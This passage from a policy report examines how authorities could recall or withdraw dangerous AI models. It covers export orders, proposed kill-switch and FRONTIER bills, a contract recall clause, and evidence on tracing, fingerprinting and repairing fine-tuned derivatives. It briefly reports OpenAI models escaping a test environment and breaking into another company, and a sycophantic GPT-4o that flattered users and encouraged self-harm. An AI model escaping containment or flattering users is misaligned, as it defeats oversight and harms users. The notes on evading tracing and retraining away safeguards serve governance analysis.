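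Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks the order had at least a plausible basis, since the rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. But he notes that this basis would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

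Whatever its legal merits, the order took effect within hours because the models ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, and nobody had to look for copies. The same letter would have had little effect on the enzyme model. The company had already posted its weights for anyone to download, and export rules exempt software that its owner has made widely available.

The table compares the powers that authorities now hold or have used.

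| Power | Trigger | What the authority can order | Finding the copies | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle recall | Safety defect or breach of a standard | Free repair, replacement or refund | Identification numbers and owner records | Five working days to report; years if the manufacturer fights |
| FDA device order | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Stop distribution, notify users, then recall | Tracking to the patient for some devices | Immediate, with a hearing within ten days |
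| Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | Reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall | No register | No fixed deadline |
| June 2026 export order | National security | Stop access by foreign nationals | All on controlled servers | Hours |

### Proposals for a federal power

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that, two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. The company wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, and it complained that the order met none of these standards. An earlier executive order, of 2 June, had set up only voluntary federal oversight.

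Two bills from July 2026 would supply such a process. One, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident. The company would have to tell users, preserve the weights and confirm that it had complied, and the department would have to verify this. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill was still pending on 6 August, when the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) published his call to pass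 it that year.

This bill concerns models that act against their operators' wishes. One of its triggers is unintended conduct by the model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A model that tells a user how to make a toxin would probably not qualify until somebody had used the toxin, and might not even then. The bill covers only hosted services from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, unless the department widens the definition.

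The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, is closer to a safety recall. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model before anyone was hurt if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. Such risks include help with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The order would take effect when the developer received it, and would have to describe any repair that would remove the danger and the conditions for lifting the suspension.

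An order under the FRONTIER Act would also apply to any model made by modifying the named model's weights, including by fine-tuning, unless the order said otherwise. But like the FTC's order against Everalbum, it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted in concert with them, so it would not bind an independent chemist who had a copy of the model.

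The bill lets the government act against the fine-tunes of a dangerous model, but in the enzyme case the original model is safe and the fine-tune is dangerous. The government could issue an order to the enzyme company itself only if the company counted as a frontier developer, which requires a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tuned a very large model might qualify, but one that started from an ordinary open-weight model would not.

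### What a recall clause would contain

The Department of Energy could put a similar power into its agreements without waiting for Congress. The table outlines a clause that would go into both the funding agreement and the laboratory's data licence. The clause would apply only to high-risk models, a term the department's templates already define.

| Element | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two independent teams find that the model gives substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon or another danger named in the agreement |
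| Decision-maker | A senior official outside the funding programme, acting on a written technical finding |
| Deadline | Stop distribution within 24 hours and submit a repair plan within five days; the order lapses after 30 days unless the official renews it |
| Flow-down | Every licence to the model, or to a model made from it, carries the same duties |
| Register of derivatives | The developer records who receives the weights, and recipients report any derivative that they share |
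| Suspension of licences | Permission to use the model and the laboratory's data stops when the order arrives, and resumes for a repaired version |
| Appeal | A request for reconsideration within 48 hours, an answer within five days, then independent review; the order stays in force throughout |

The trigger would cause the most argument. In June, Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same thing. The FRONTIER Act would make that defence difficult, because it excuses publicly accessible information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. This prevents each careless release from becoming an excuse for the next one. But withdrawing one model does little good if a user can get the same answer from another in a minute. As a compromise, a clause could count information from other models as publicly accessible only if anyone may download those models,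 since nobody can withdraw them.

Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. A contract clause could base the choice between a fix and a withdrawal on similar scores. If the flaw were narrow and hard to find, the developer could keep the model online while repairing the flaw.

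An official outside the programme would avoid the funder's conflict of interest, but would still need technical advice. CAISI could do the testing, as it did in June, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also sent the Anthropic order and the letter to Harvard. It would therefore be safer to have a national laboratory with relevant expertise repeat the tests. The written finding should be public except for details that would help an attacker.

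Flow-down and suspension depend on how the developer licenses the model. The enzyme company could not offer its fine-tune under Apache 2.0 alone, because that licence is irrevocable. If the original developer had used Apache 2.0, the company could still add conditions to its own changes, which Apache permits. Since nobody knows whether copyright protects weights, each user should also promise in a contract to stop using the model when notified. Otherwise users who ignored the order could argue that they never needed a licence.

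The clause also needs consequences for breach. American courts will not enforce a contract term meant to punish, so the department could not simply copy the bills' daily fines. It could demand repayment of part of the award, agree in advance on a reasonable estimate of damages, ask a court for an injunction, or seek to exclude the company from future federal awards. For a small company, help may work better than threats, and the department could offer time on its supercomputers to retrain the model.

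According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a June 2026 national security memorandum tells agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. Federal contracts therefore need an explicit exception, because one could otherwise require a supplier to switch off a model while another requires the supplier to keep it running.

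### The clause in the enzyme case

Suppose the enzyme company had accepted this clause before training its model. It would have had to ask chemists to register and accept a licence before downloading the weights. When the outside researchers reported the toxin problem a month later, a laboratory could perhaps have confirmed it within three days. The official would have issued the order on the fourth day, and the company would have had to take down the weights by the fifth. Under the existing templates, the company could have kept them online throughout a notice period of at least 30 days.

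If the company did nothing, it would lose permission to use the laboratory's measurements and the model trained on them. The department could also offer registered users a repaired version, if it had the rights to do so. A chemist using the model for legitimate work would be without it for perhaps a few weeks.

The clause would do little about the first month's downloads. Somebody who wanted the toxin could have registered under a false name and kept the file. The vehicle recalls suggest that many well-meaning users would not respond either, since a large share of owners never bring their cars in, even though an unrepaired car endangers its own driver. The clause's main benefit would be to prevent downloads from the second month on.

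A waiting period would therefore improve the clause considerably. If the clause had required the company to offer a high-risk model only as a hosted service for its first 90 days, the researchers would have found the flaw while every copy was still on a server. The company could then have fixed or withdrawn the model as quickly as Anthropic did. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait three months, which is a long time in a field where a model may be out of date within a year. But the delay would apply only to models that could plausibly help with weapons.

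### Arguments for and against

The best argument for a recall clause is that the department can adopt one now. It is largely free to choose the terms of its Genesis Mission awards, and its templates already include automatic penalties for foreign transfers. Congress has been much slower, and when the kill switch bill appeared, Roll Call reported that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI.

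The department's data also gives it bargaining power. A company can rent computers from many suppliers, but it may have no other source for decades of measurements from a national laboratory. The largest AI companies depend less on the department and could still refuse.

Companies might prefer a recall clause to government action without one. In June, Anthropic had no agreed standard to meet and no hearing, and the letter it received did not explain the security concern in detail. A developer that had signed a recall clause would know in advance what could trigger an order, who would decide and how to get the order lifted.

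A contract binds only those who accept it. Flow-down clauses extend it to honest users, but not to thieves, people who get the file from a friend, or many users abroad. A statute could reach more of these people, though not all of them. A recall clause would therefore be incomplete, as is every recall system in operation. The FDA, for example, has far stronger powers and still can't recall a device from a patient's home.

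A second worry is that the clause would deter partners. The evidence from march-in and NIH's pricing clause suggests a modest effect on most companies, but a recall clause could also deter their customers. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to identify every internal tool that relied on frontier models and be ready to switch. A business may avoid a model that could be withdrawn suddenly. The department could reduce this fear by letting customers return to an earlier, safer version during a recall, an option that the kill switch bill also lists.

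The most serious objection to a recall clause is that officials could misuse it for political ends. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the action against Anthropic as vindication of the Pentagon's earlier break with the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Just Security describes a suspicion that senior officials pick favourites, and reports alarm in Europe about depending on American AI. A recall clause would give such officials another tool, and it might be easier to abuse than a regulation, because a company that has agreed to a procedure in a contract will find that procedure harder to challenge in court.

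Requiring two independent tests, public reasons and automatic expiry would make a pretext harder to sustain, but a determined administration could still choose compliant testers. Officials have already withdrawn Anthropic's models without such a clause, on a contested reading of export law, so a narrow clause with an appeal would add less to their power than if they had no other means of recall. Adopting one without the safeguards just to get it signed quickly would still be unwise.

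Finally, the clause would cover few models. Private companies train the most capable ones mainly with their own money and data, and the department could not recall those by contract. The two bills, however, leave out most small scientific models because of their thresholds for revenue and computing power. A model fine-tuned to design enzymes may be dangerous because of its specialised data, even if it is neither large nor profitable, and the laboratory that supplies the data can set the terms.

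## Whether derivative models can be traced, repaired or withdrawn in practice

Even if nobody disputes a recall order, its effect depends mainly on who holds the model's weights by then. That could be only the provider, a few licensees whose names the laboratory knows, or anyone who has downloaded the file.

### A closed model on its provider's servers

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update, which finished rolling out on Friday 25 April, was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Outside evaluators also found it encouraging self-harm, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Late on Sunday OpenAI eased the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation.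 On Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had the old weights and only had to run them in place of the new ones. Users did not have to install anything. OpenAI was slower to recognise the problem. Before the release, some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good and it went ahead.

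A rollback works only if a safe earlier version exists. The enzyme company could go back to the original developer's model, but chemists would lose everything the laboratory's measurements had added. Repairing the new model would take longer, as it did during Anthropic's 18-day withdrawal.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model on the provider's servers. Each customer's version has its own changes to the weights, so rolling back the parent model does not necessarily change that version. But the provider knows which fine-tunes it hosts and can suspend them all at once.

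### A fine-tune held by a few licensees

If the enzyme company had licensed its weights to ten drug firms instead of posting them, it could have sent all ten a repaired version and asked each for a sworn statement that it had deleted the old one. The FTC relied on similar statements from Everalbum, and these would have the same weakness.

Technical tests could catch some violations. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a related audit, in which a customer pays a contractor to fine-tune a particular model and checks that later updates still descend from it. The enzyme company could likewise check that a licensee's current model descends from the repaired weights. But testing that model could not show that the licensee had deleted all its copies of the old weights.

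The company could also put a different fingerprint in each licensee's copy before delivery. An inserted fingerprint is a hidden behavior that the developer trains into the model, such as an unusual response to certain questions. If a copy leaked, its fingerprint would identify the licensee it came from.

Such fingerprints survive ordinary further training fairly well. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), researchers fine-tuned fingerprinted models on four datasets and could still identify every one. Between 87 and 99 percent of questions in the fingerprint's own subject area triggered it, and no questions outside that area did. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on two other datasets, and that the fingerprints also survived compression. A licensee that knew about the fingerprint and tried to erase it might still succeed.

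### Weights that anyone can download

Developers cannot recall open-weight models after releasing them, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts. The previous year's edition, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with OpenAI's release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have reversed. People were downloading that model from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

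*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) advises suspending a release if the model crosses a red line. If the danger emerges only after release, it says, the wider ecosystem has to respond, because nobody can undo the release. Z.AI develops open-weight models itself and has no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

Taking a model off its hosting site still stops people from finding the model through an ordinary search and disrupts software that fetches the weights from the site by name.

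An authority could also act beyond the hosting site. The Tech Policy Press commentary *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a US ban could reach cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose computers many people would need to run a banned model. That argument works well for the largest models, which need expensive hardware, but is weaker for a small scientific model like the enzyme company's, which a chemist could probably run on a single workstation. A US ban would also have little power over foreign hosting sites.

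### How far models spread and which licence terms survive

A recall has to reach derivatives as well as copies. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of their examples, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded derivatives. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization, which compresses a model. The other 128 all descended from two of those eighteen.

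Some model families extend to nearly 40 generations, but most have far fewer. The study's counts imply that about 21 percent of the 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent also had a recorded grandparent, and 6 percent had a recorded great-grandparent. An authority tracing a dangerous model would therefore deal mostly with its children and grandchildren. These figures leave out derivatives whose developers did not name the model they started from.

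Laufer and colleagues found that in 15 percent of 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models, the derivative had a different licence from its parent. The new licence was usually more permissive and sometimes appeared to breach the parent's terms. The derivative's documentation was also about half as long as the parent's.

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied restrictions on harmful uses, the closest existing equivalent to a recall term. They collected 2,142,823 model repositories from Hugging Face and identified 1,033,781 links between parent models and their derivatives. They traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models that carried use restrictions. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 generations. At that rate, about 59 percent would still show a restriction after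 one generation and 20 percent after three.

In the same study, an outsider could work out from public information which terms applied to only 38 percent of first-generation derivatives and 9 percent of seventh-generation ones, though the share did not fall steadily in between. The obligations may still exist in law, but a user who has never seen a recall term is unlikely to obey it.

Licence terms attached to data are often lost as well. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 364,917 datasets, 1,627,519 models and 136,375 software repositories. When a dataset's licence ruled out commercial use, the resulting model kept that kind of licence in only 20.7 percent of cases. When developers built a model into an application, they replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5 percent of cases.

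Developers often neglect even the duty to include the licence text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) studied 124,278 supply chains running from a dataset through a model to an application. Of the 4,077 models they checked with permissive labels such as Apache 2.0, 95.8 percent lacked the full licence text. Only 27.59 percent of models trained on datasets with proper notices preserved those notices.

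These results suggest that a flow-down clause would work poorly, but they do not prove it, because hardly anybody enforces the existing terms and a developer who had signed a contract with a federal laboratory might take more care. The hosting site could also help. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that made models with no stated licence inherit their parents' terms, and found that it had no effect until the site applied it to well over half of them. Many of these models had no ancestor with a licence to inherit. A rule that gave every such model a definite licence, restrictive by default, began to help when the site applied it to a quarter of them.

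### Linking a fine-tune to its parent

When a developer does not name the parent model, a provenance test can often identify it. Some tests compare the weights directly. Others need only the suspect model's answers, so they are useful when a company offers the model only through a website.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests the suspect on multiple-choice questions that the parent gets wrong in a distinctive way. The parent picks the same wrong option even when the options are reordered, and unrelated models rarely pick it. In one demonstration with 40 such questions, a fine-tune agreed with its parent on 39, while an unrelated model agreed with that parent on 10. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) instead uses prompts that make the parent favour one word over another, and checks whether the suspect favours the same words.

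A match shows that two models are related, but it may not show which came first. This matters in the enzyme case because the original developer's model is safe and the authority should leave it alone. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by comparing the two models with a third from the same family. If two teams independently fine-tune one parent, their changes to the weights, measured from the parent, usually point in unrelated directions. But measured from one of the children, the parent and the other child lie in a similar direction, because reaching either means undoing that child's own training.

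If two child models differ from their parent by changes that are equal in size and at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the directions to the other two models is 0 when measured from the parent and about 0.71 when measured from either child. The test therefore treats the model with the lowest cosine as the parent.

| Test | Access to the suspect | Sample | Correct results | False positives |
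|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier relatedness test, run by Li and colleagues | Answers | 160 related pairs, 2,400 controls | 91.3% of related pairs found | 1 in 2,400 |
| Zhang and colleagues, altered models | Answers | 770 pairs | 87.8% of related pairs found | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, models in varied deployments | Answers | 1,260 pairs | 93.5% of related pairs found | 1% |
| *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, after further training | Answers | Derivatives of five base models | 87–96% found | 0–1.5% |
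| Li and colleagues, which model is the parent | Weights | 176 models in 16 families | 95.3% of decisions correct | Not applicable |

These rates are good enough to investigate a particular suspect model but much less suitable for searching an entire hosting site. A false-positive rate of 1 percent across 2.1 million repositories would produce about 21,000 false alarms, so an investigator would first have to narrow the search by size, subject or design.

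The enzyme model is a harder case because the original model probably has many other fine-tunes, all harmless. The authority would need to separate these siblings from the enzyme model's descendants. Li and colleagues could tell parent-child pairs from sibling pairs with a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on the two kinds) of 82.4 percent. That is high enough to provide a lead but too low to justify taking down somebody's model. A fingerprint inserted in the enzyme model before release would help more, because the siblings would not have it.

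A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can make tracing harder. Zhang and colleagues assume that the suspect model's provider is not trying to evade the test, and Concordia AI and Z.AI note that people can defeat existing tracing methods with some effort.

### Identifying a dataset

A laboratory that supplied only data will find it harder to prove that a model derives from its work than the developer of a parent model will. A fine-tuned model starts as a complete copy of its parent, so traces of the parent remain throughout the weights. A small dataset of enzyme measurements changes those weights only slightly, and another laboratory's measurements of the same enzymes might change them in much the same way.

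Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the examples it trained on, and the method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* assumes that later fine-tunes inherit this increase. A laboratory could compare the suspect model's predictions for measurements the laboratory had released with its predictions for similar, unreleased measurements. A clear difference would suggest that the developer used the data. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) also addresses how to identify a fine-tune's training data, but there is much less evidence on this than on identifying parent models, so datasets should not be treated as equally identifiable.

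The laboratory could improve its chances of tracing a model by giving each recipient a slightly different version of the data, for instance with harmless variations in the last decimal place. It would have to check that a model learned these variations. The enzyme company's own model is simpler to trace because the Genesis Mission agreements require training logs, but someone outside those agreements who fine-tuned the model again would not have to keep any. None of these tests can reveal federal funding, which developers may not disclose, as patent owners sometimes do not.

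### Why a repair does not spread

A fine-tuned model is a separate file that has no link to its parent model after training. If the enzyme model has weights *E*, a chemist who trains it further gets *E + c*, where *c* is the change from the chemist's own data. When the company later publishes a repaired version, *E + r*, where *r* is the repair, the chemist's file is still *E + c* and still has the original flaw.

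To get the repair, the chemist could fine-tune the corrected model again with the same data, or add *r* to the existing file. Adding *r* takes less computation, but the two changes may interfere with each other, so somebody would have to test the result. Repeating the fine-tuning could weaken the repaired model's refusals again. Compressed copies are easier to replace because their makers can run the same compression on the new weights, but the makers still have to do it. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that nothing guarantees downstream developers will adopt a fix.

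*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites evidence that prompts designed to attack a parent model work better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts designed to attack unrelated models. A weakness in a popular model can therefore pass to thousands of derivatives automatically, but each derivative's developer has to apply the repair.

People can also undo a repair. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) concludes that methods for protecting open-weight models remain immature, and that further training can restore dangerous knowledge that developers tried to remove. Leaving the knowledge out from the beginning is more durable. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on potentially dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. These models withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with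 safeguards added afterwards, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt.

This result comes too late for the enzyme company, because the original developer chose most of the training data and filtering it now would mean training the model again from the start. The company can repair its model well enough to protect honest users, but it cannot stop a determined person from removing the repair.

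### The enzyme recall in numbers

The following figures are illustrative, except for the rates taken from real studies. Suppose 3,000 people downloaded the enzyme model in its first month under a licence that required registration. They published 60 derivatives, and other people downloaded each of those 20 times, which adds 1,200 copies. The company then receives a valid order to withdraw the model.

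Of the 3,000 original users, 2,400 gave a working address. If three-quarters of them delete their copies, roughly the share of recalled American vehicles that owners have repaired, 1,800 copies are deleted. Half of the developers who published derivatives kept the registration requirement, so the company can reach another 600 people, of whom 450 delete their copies at the same rate. In total, 2,250 of the 4,200 copies are deleted.

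| How the company released the model | Copies when the order arrives | Copies deleted | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own servers only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| To ten licensees | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| As a public download | 4,200 | 2,250 | 1,950 |

The company also asks the hosting site to remove the 60 derivatives. Forty-five name the enzyme model as their parent and are easy to find. The other 15 are among 100 chemistry models that descend from the same original model as the enzyme model, and the remaining 85 don't derive from the enzyme model. A test that classifies 82.4 percent of each group correctly would flag 12 of the 15 derivatives and wrongly flag 15 of the 85 other models. More than half of the flagged models would not be derivatives of the enzyme model, so someone has to examine each one before the site removes any of them.

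The withdrawal still does considerable good. If another 3,000 people would have downloaded the model in the second month and the removal deters 90 percent of them, it prevents 2,700 downloads, more than the 1,950 copies remaining from the first month. Most of those copies probably belong to chemists who ignored an email or never received one, but anyone who downloaded the model to make the toxin almost certainly still has a copy.
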